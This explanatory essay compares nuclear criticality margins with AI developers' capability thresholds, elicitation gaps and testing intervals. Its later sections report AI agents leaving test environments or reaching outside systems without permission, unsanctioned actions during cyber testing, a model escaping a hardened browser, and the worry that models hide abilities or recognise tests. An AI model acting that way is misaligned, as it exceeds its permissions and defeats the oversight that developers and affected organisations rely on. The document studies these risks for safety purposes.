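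A margin in k also differs from a margin in material. In a compact metal assembly, for example, raising k from 0.9 to 1 takes about a quarter of the critical mass. In other systems, a little extra water can raise k sharply. Operators can't read k from a gauge, so engineers convert the limit on k into quantities that staff can check, such as the width of a vessel or the mass in it.

### Materials outside the checked range

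A bias is valid only within the area of applicability, the range of materials and conditions that the benchmarks cover. For a case just outside it, an engineer can extend the trend in the bias. Suppose the benchmarks cover uranium with between 2 and 5 percent uranium-235, and the bias changes steadily from −0.005 to −0.011 over that range. Continuing the line to 6 percent gives −0.013. ANSI/ANS-8.1 allows this, but the engineer has to add margin in case the trend changes.

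For 20 percent, the same line gives −0.041. That figure is based entirely on data from a narrow range far from 20 percent, so the engineer would look for benchmarks with more highly enriched uranium before relying on it.

AI developers go outside the range they have checked whenever they use small models to predict a larger model's capabilities, and they cannot estimate how much extra margin a change of architecture requires.

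### Double contingency

A correct limit on fissile material won't protect anyone if a vessel holds twice as much as the log shows. ANSI/ANS-8.1 therefore recommends the double contingency principle, which says that designers should arrange a process so that a criticality accident is possible only if at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions are present at the same time.

For example, a plant could set the batch size small enough that two batches in one vessel would stay subcritical. If an operator loaded the vessel twice, an accident would still require a second contingency, such as a leak that surrounds the vessel with water.

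The protection depends heavily on the two failures being independent. If double loading and the leak are each present on one day in 1,000 and are unrelated, both are present on one day in a million. If a tenth of double loadings have a cause that also produces the leak, both are present on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

In August, OpenAI described a similar rule for the networks on which it trains and tests its models. It designed the controls so that an attacker or model that compromises one workload or supporting service can't reach the internet through that alone. It is harder to establish that two failures are independent here than in the case of a leak and a double batch, because a model skilled enough to find a flaw in one barrier may well find one in the next.

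### How developers word their thresholds

Nuclear engineers subtract their margins from a fixed value of k = 1, whereas AI developers must first decide where the threshold is. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the higher of two levels for AI research if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

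A model meets Anthropic's more severe threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and compares what the team could do using the model with what it could do using the best AI models of 2023. Alongside the doubling in pace, Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a similar test, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

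Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level in AI self-improvement if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the acceleration would have lasted for months before anyone could confirm it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, for which OpenAI gives no number.

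Developers also rewrite these definitions. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. Under the current version, a model reaches that level if it can do this in many hardened critical systems, which is a lower threshold. OpenAI had described its early levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

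Anthropic revised one of its thresholds in April 2026, another in May and the first again in July. In the July revision, it decided that steady AI progress would not count as crossing the threshold for AI research, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, because a steady trend might continue. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change may well be an improvement, but a developer can't build up a record of its errors in estimating the distance to a threshold if the definition keeps changing.

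### Test intervals and the numerical buffers of 2023 and 2024

The first AI frameworks did contain numbers, expressed in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency. If a new method needs half the arithmetic for the same result, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer below each threshold. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, staff should get a warning from the tests at 100 units. In the worst case, they would test a model at 99 units, find nothing, and not test again until 396. The warning would be late, but the model would still have only two-thirds of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the fourfold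 testing interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

The arithmetic was sound, but nobody knew how much effective compute the 600 stood for. To set the alarm correctly, staff needed to know how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score, but nobody had trained a dangerous model to compare against.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer", although it still hoped to have one eventually. Staff instead had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic also dropped a rule that testers should use 1 percent of compute for elicitation.

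OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved away from numbers too:

| Developer | Earlier test interval | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4× in effective compute or three months of later improvements (2023), then 4× or six months (2024) | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI | Every 2× in effective compute (2023) | Before each release that might reach a new threshold, and during training if forecasts suggest severe risk |
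| Google DeepMind | Every 6× in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if later versions are materially more capable |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in 2024 because testing every three months had forced its teams to run frequent evaluations when they wanted to run thorough ones and improve their methods. Progress has since become much faster. At METR's latest rate, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they more than triple in six months. Anthropic partly allows for this by publishing a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks in AI research or misalignment than earlier models.

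A fixed ratio, such as a fourfold increase in compute, also stays the same however close the threshold is. In an approach to critical, by contrast, experimenters at Sandia went halfway to the predicted threshold each time, so their steps shrank as they came closer. When OpenAI published its twofold interval, Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the biggest danger was failing to anticipate a discontinuous change. An interval in compute protects a developer only if abilities grow gradually within it.

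### Margins in the current frameworks

Google DeepMind still uses the term "safety buffer". For each critical level, it defines an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If rapid progress makes the buffer too small, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold. Its framework doesn't specify the buffer's size, and states that assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

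Google DeepMind can also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This could be reasonable, since an alert that triggers too early gives little information. But a nuclear engineer who wanted to raise a limit on k after a system had exceeded it would need new benchmarks or a better justified margin. Google DeepMind's framework asks for further analysis, with experts as needed, but does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

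For its automated tests, OpenAI sets scores in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds. A model that passes one may have reached a capability threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders then weighs all the evidence and can order slower and more expensive tests, such as trials by human experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI comes closest to describing a margin in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. There it promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example, that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Chelyabinsk-70 applied the same logic in its rule that staff should assume every unmeasured system was critical.

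OpenAI took this approach with Astra. It announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and concluded 25 days later that the model met that level. In between, experts tested Astra on well-protected software. According to OpenAI, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI says it also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The rule gave OpenAI over three weeks to strengthen safeguards before it was sure, but no warning before Astra existed, because the results that prompted the announcement came from tests of Astra itself over the preceding few days.

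This kind of margin grows when the tests are inconclusive, much as the limit on k falls when benchmarks are scarce. But if a test badly underestimates a model, staff may confidently rule out an ability that the model has, and the rule then provides no margin.

### The European code's safety margin

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin suited to that risk.

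The margin must account for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, and that attackers get around the safeguards. On errors in the assessment, the code mentions tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

Nuclear engineers measure historical accuracy when they validate criticality software. A developer who took this example literally would list its past judgements about how close its models were to a threshold, compare them with what it later learned, and base the margin on its errors. The code does not prescribe a formula or a minimum number of past cases, and none of the three companies' frameworks contains such a list. Developers can satisfy the requirement with a reasoned argument, as OpenAI does with its example.

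### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and the most that anyone could get it to do. It is the nearest AI counterpart to a nuclear code's bias. A large gap makes a model look further from a threshold than it is, just as a negative bias makes an assembly look further from criticality than it is.

Published measurements suggest the gap can be large. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined improvements that developers can add to a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and supporting software. For each one, it estimated how much more training compute would have given the same gain on a relevant benchmark. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. They typically cost less than 1 percent as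 much as the original training.

A gap of that size could exceed a sixfold buffer. In the earlier example, a model with 100 units of compute sets off the alarm, and the danger seems to be a factor of six away, at 600 units. If the testers had overlooked an improvement worth a factor of 20, the model could perform like one with 2,000 units on the tasks that the improvement suits, well past the danger point. The error depends on what the testers missed, and there would be no such gap if they had already used the improvement.

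In *Project Naptime* (2024), Google security researchers Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand gave language models the tools that a human researcher would use, including a debugger and a way to browse code, along with room to reason and several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one set of tests from a public cybersecurity benchmark, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set. Someone who relied on the benchmark's original results would have thought that models could hardly do the first kind of task.

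These figures come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the gap for today's leading models could be larger or smaller. OpenAI tries to narrow this gap by testing versions that almost never refuse requests, at their highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to find a way around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

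An engineer can find a bias by subtracting 1, the known k of a critical benchmark, from the calculated value. Testers can't calculate the gap this way because they don't know the most that a model can do, so they learn its size only when somebody gets a better result from the model.

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability in full, while poorer demonstrations gave less reliable results. Reinforcement learning often worked when they could score answers but had no demonstrations. These models are the closest thing in AI to critical benchmarks,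 but deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than ones nobody has yet found.

Google DeepMind expects a smaller gap for AI research than for other areas, because it doubts that outsiders will work much harder than its own staff to speed up AI research with its models. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, in addition to tests. A developer can't do the same for biological weapons, because its daily work doesn't show how useful a model would be to someone building one.

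### Warning levels below the threshold

A capability threshold often describes the end of a long process, such as designing, producing and releasing a new biological weapon. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so evaluators judge a model by its results on parts of it. This makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold than above it, because missing or doubtful evidence at any one stage is enough to decide that the model hasn't crossed.

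When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that a model can spend a long time in an ambiguous zone where tests show neither that the model is safe nor that it is dangerous. In 2025 it had already given Claude Opus 4 stronger protections while still unsure whether the model required them. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed its threshold for helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for new kinds, and it added protections against both.

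Intermediate warning levels would tie precautions to results that developers can measure for a single stage. Developers might measure how much time novices save with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. For example, a developer could commit in advance to restricting access if the model cut the time for some difficult stage from ten days to five or fewer. If the stage then took four days in a trial, the developer would have to restrict access or explain publicly why it had not, whatever its staff thought about the remaining stages. The developer would still need judgement to choose the stages and the numbers, but would make those choices before seeing the results.

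Google DeepMind (2025) already applied some safeguards before models reached its critical levels, and in April 2026 it added lower thresholds called tracked capability levels. One covers weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The levels provide an earlier trigger, but "significant" harm is no easier to measure than "severe" harm. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research may be sensible, but does not set any.

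Critics of buffers object that setting the line earlier only changes when a model crosses it. Some training run will still cross the line, and the developer has to decide beforehand which precautions that run needs. If the next fourfold increase in compute has a 10 percent chance of taking the model across, it isn't obvious whether the developer should go ahead under the existing precautions. A developer who accepted that risk five times in a row would have a 41 percent chance of at least one crossing (1 − 0.9⁵). The critics would therefore prefer stronger precautions to be in place before any run that might need them.

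Defenders of this approach reply that the tests are meant to trigger a warning while the model is still safe, which leaves time to strengthen the precautions. They see the risk of missing signs of dangerous capability as an engineering problem that developers can address with more sensitive tests, rather than a flaw in the approach.

The limit of 0.93 on a calculated k is also useful because it leaves a margin below the critical value of 1. A system at 0.94 breaks the rule but is still subcritical, so staff can correct the mistake before anyone is hurt. An AI warning level would help in the same way if a model that reached it still needed substantial progress to become dangerous, and the developer could prepare within that time. The critics' objection is strongest for abilities that appear abruptly, because a single training run could carry a model past both the warning level and the danger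 threshold.

### Measured error and judgement

Nuclear engineers and AI developers have to allow for similar kinds of error, but they know very different amounts about them.

| Kind of error | Fissile material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the method | Bias, from critical benchmarks | Elicitation gap, measured for some older models and tests |
| Scatter around the average | Statistical allowance | Published for some scores, but with no set conversion into a margin |
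| Errors that nobody has identified | Administrative margin, from convention and judgement | Judgement |
| Change between checks | Limits on each operation | Regular reports, tests before release and alert thresholds |

Some AI measurements, such as Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, come with error estimates. A developer could use these estimates to set a margin if its threshold were a score on the same scale. But developers' thresholds describe outcomes such as a novice making a weapon, and nobody has measured how many index points or hours of time horizon separate a given model from such an outcome.

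The sixfold buffer was the most precise margin any of the three companies published, but it was also based on a judgement about how often to test. Google DeepMind may use test results to set its alert thresholds, but it has to judge how far below a critical level to put them. OpenAI decides case by case what it can rule out.

Judgement plays a smaller part in the nuclear limit because engineers apply it after subtracting the known errors. If a regulator halved the administrative margin in the first example, the limit would rise from 0.93 to 0.955 but would still allow for the measured bias and scatter. If an AI developer's judgement turned out to be too optimistic, there would be no measured allowance to protect against the error.

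## What happens when an experiment crosses the threshold

A safety margin makes an accidental crossing less likely but can't rule one out. How bad a crossing is depends on whether the process stops by itself, how soon anyone notices, how far the harm spreads, and how much of it people can undo.

### How an excursion ends

Most excursions slow themselves down. Each fission releases heat, which expands the material, so neutrons escape more easily and k falls. In a metal assembly, this happens within a fraction of a second. In a solution, fragments of the split nuclei also break water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the bubbles push the liquid apart. Boiling has the same effect if the liquid gets hot enough.

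Suppose an assembly jumps to 10 cents above prompt criticality, and each unit of heat lowers its reactivity by one cent. If no heat escapes, the simple theory of such bursts gives this sequence:

| Heat released (units) | Position relative to prompt critical | What the reaction is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cents above | Growing very fast |
| 10 | At prompt critical | At peak power |
| 20 | 10 cents below | Burst over, slower reaction continues |
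| 110 | 100 cents below (k = 1) | No longer able to grow |

The burst continues past the second row because power peaks when growth stops, so the assembly releases about as much heat while power falls as it did while power rose. Delayed neutrons then keep a slower reaction going until the assembly has heated enough to bring k down to 1.

A first burst of 10¹⁷ fissions, a typical order of magnitude for a solution accident, releases about 3 million joules, less than a kilowatt-hour. The radiation can kill people nearby, but the vessel often stays intact.

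Some solution accidents went on for hours partly because the vessel stayed intact. Bubbles rise out of the liquid within seconds, and the liquid gradually cools. As it becomes denser, k climbs above 1 again and another pulse follows. The pulses may settle into a steady reaction that produces heat as fast as the vessel loses it. The reaction continues until a lasting change stops it, such as enough water boiling away or someone adding a neutron absorber. At Tokaimura, a water jacket kept cooling the vessel and reflecting neutrons into it for nearly 20 hours, until workers drained the jacket.

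A trained AI model has no comparable brake. Its abilities don't wear off with use, and they last as long as somebody keeps its weights, the trained values of its parameters. The thresholds for AI research also involve a feedback loop. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's researchers think much of the speedup comes from AI itself.

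So the feedback may be the opposite of that in a fissile solution, where heat slows the reaction. Shortages of chips or good ideas could still limit the feedback, but nobody knows when. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that this uncertainty makes it hard to confidently bound the risk even for the next few months. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

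### Alarms and late discoveries

Plants that handle enough fissile material to go critical usually have criticality alarms, which respond to gamma rays or neutrons. The US regulation 10 CFR 70.24 requires a system that can detect an excursion giving a dose of 20 rads within a minute at a distance of two metres. Roughly twenty times that dose would kill half of the people exposed if they were not treated. The regulation also requires two detectors to cover each area.

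A criticality alarm can't prevent the first burst, which may be over before anyone moves, but it can get people out before another and warn those in other rooms. Every excursion gives off penetrating radiation, so engineers can install a detector without knowing which vessel will go critical or why.

Nothing similar happens when a model acquires a dangerous ability, so staff have to test for it, and the results may be inconclusive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, nearly four months after July 15.

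Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. According to the securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice, but it leaves no agreed date for the crossing and no test result that marks it.

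More access might not have settled the date. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

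METR had already examined another part of the same risk report, on whether models might act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

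Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

Their doubt about detection matters because a clean result is less informative when the tests are more likely to miss a high risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1 percent if the tests detect a high risk 99 percent of the time, but only to about 5 percent if they detect it half the time.

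A model's capabilities can also exceed the range a test can measure. METR estimated in March that an early version of Claude Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. At the current rate of doubling, that interval covers almost ten months of progress. METR has since added harder tasks, but a developer can need a new test just when a model becomes most worrying.

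During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had left test environments or reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic found some of its cases long after they happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found three incidents. It then discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January that nobody had identified until August.

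Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. AI developers are better off in this respect than a plant without alarms, where an excursion may leave little trace. A developer that keeps complete records can search them later, although Anthropic's first search shows how easily it can overlook some of them.

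A single test run may miss the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. At that rate, there would have been a 79 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions in a single run.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons. If a filter has blocked no requests, staff can't tell whether it is off or whether nobody has asked for anything dangerous, so they have to test the filter itself.

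### How far the harm spreads

The radiation dose from an excursion falls roughly with the square of the distance, so at a quarter of a mile it is about 160,000 times lower than at one metre, even before allowing for shielding by the air. This is why the unplanned bursts at Los Alamos did not harm the remote operators. None of the process accidents in the survey by McLaughlin and colleagues had significant radiation consequences outside the site. Only Tokaimura measurably exposed the public, and those doses were low.

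Distance doesn't protect anyone from an agent that can use a network. Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. These events have not been catastrophic, and the number of organisations does not measure how badly any of them suffered. But it does show that a test can affect people who had no part in it and did not know it was happening.

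Releasing a model spreads an undetected ability further still, because everyone who uses the model may have access to that ability. Developers who keep a model inside the company can limit who uses it and what it connects to. But they also tend to use new models for their own research, which could spread the effects to the next generation of models.

### What people can undo

Draining a vessel or adding an absorber ends an excursion but can't reverse the radiation doses people have already received. But once the reaction has stopped for good, it can't restart elsewhere without more fissile material and another suitable arrangement.

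A developer can shut down a model in moments and delete its weights, but if somebody has copied the weights, the copy can still run on any suitable computers. Whoever has the copy can also train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack says that leading AI companies are not on course to protect their systems against a determined state. He is mainly concerned that another country could take the American lead overnight by stealing a model, but the theft would also end the developer's control over a dangerous model.

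Turning an agent off won't undo some actions it has already completed, such as reading private information, sending a message or publishing a working attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately considers reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models. The company thinks it is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm of either kind, at least when the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. For irreversible threats, it would have to stop the action before it is complete, because finding it later in the transcripts would not be enough.

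### The delays of late 2026

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Parrack adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. He argues that a steadier pace might therefore slow overall progress only slightly.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against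 misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future ones. The wait, which may grow longer, is somewhat like the pause between steps in an approach to critical.

A wait is most useful if staff can learn what they need before it ends. A 14-day wait would have ended before OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra, which took 25 days, and before Anthropic found the January incident, which took about seven months, though staff might have learned enough by then to extend it. The wait also restricts only one use of a model, so it doesn't prevent theft or stop an agent from reaching outside systems during a test.

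Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period for the whole industry, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The AI Futures Project modelled both versions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives its median estimates of how long each would postpone two milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
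|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that developers keep up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for the longer version also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. He says the uncertainty is high.

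In this model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because he compares it with the gap between the leading American developers, who are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland's estimates cover how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, but not what Anthropic could accomplish in six weeks. If Anthropic made its weights much harder to steal in that time, crossing the threshold would do less damage even if it were barely delayed. The waiting period also gives a developer practice at slowing down, which is partly why Lifland welcomes it.

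Parrack's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time developers need. He doesn't think they are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement to slow it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes developers can build it safely. Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, since it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

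### Contained crossings as a way to learn

Critical experiments, which supplied the benchmarks for today's calculations, support the view that a small crossing can be an acceptable way to learn. In his foreword to the Los Alamos accident survey, Paxton contrasts these experiments, in which distance protected the operators, with a serious accident in a Los Alamos process plant that relied on safe working practices to protect operators, rather than on built-in features such as shielding.

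AI developers also learn things from crossings that they can't learn from smaller models, as OpenAI did with Astra. The known incidents have led to improvements too, and Anthropic says it has now found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It searched for further incidents as serious as the first four and found none, and METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. This is reasonable evidence that developers could survive crossings like those so far.

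Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that becomes weaker as models improve. Contained tests provided only part of the reassurance about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), evaluators wrote that they would have been less confident that the model posed a low risk if it had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

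The case against contained crossings is that some abilities help a model defeat the containment. A thick concrete wall stops the same share of neutrons whether the burst is weak or strong, so engineers can calculate the largest plausible burst and build the wall to match. Developers, however, rely largely on software to isolate a model, and a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software has the skill it would need to get out. OpenAI's tests found that Astra already has this kind of skill, since it could break out of a hardened browser.

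Unlike a neutron source, a model could also make the measurements misleading by recognising an experiment and behaving differently during it. In its August report, Anthropic lists the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

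The two sides draw different lessons from the incidents partly because the causes are open to interpretation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were best understood as a technical mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms that includes the letter, and Amodei concedes that the company could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

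Better containment would largely solve the problem if poor security were the only cause, much as remote control protected experimenters from a slip of the hand. The alignment problems make containment less likely to be enough, because a model that will do harm to finish a task may keep testing any barrier that blocks it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

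How well containment works may depend on the ability being tested. A model on an isolated computer that knows how to make a dangerous pathogen can't make one itself, so developers can contain that ability reasonably well if they protect the weights and control who reads the model's answers. They have much less reason to rely on containment when they test a model's ability to break into computers or mislead evaluators. They would need to know that the barriers would hold against a more skilled model than any they have tried, and they can't learn that from tests on weaker models.
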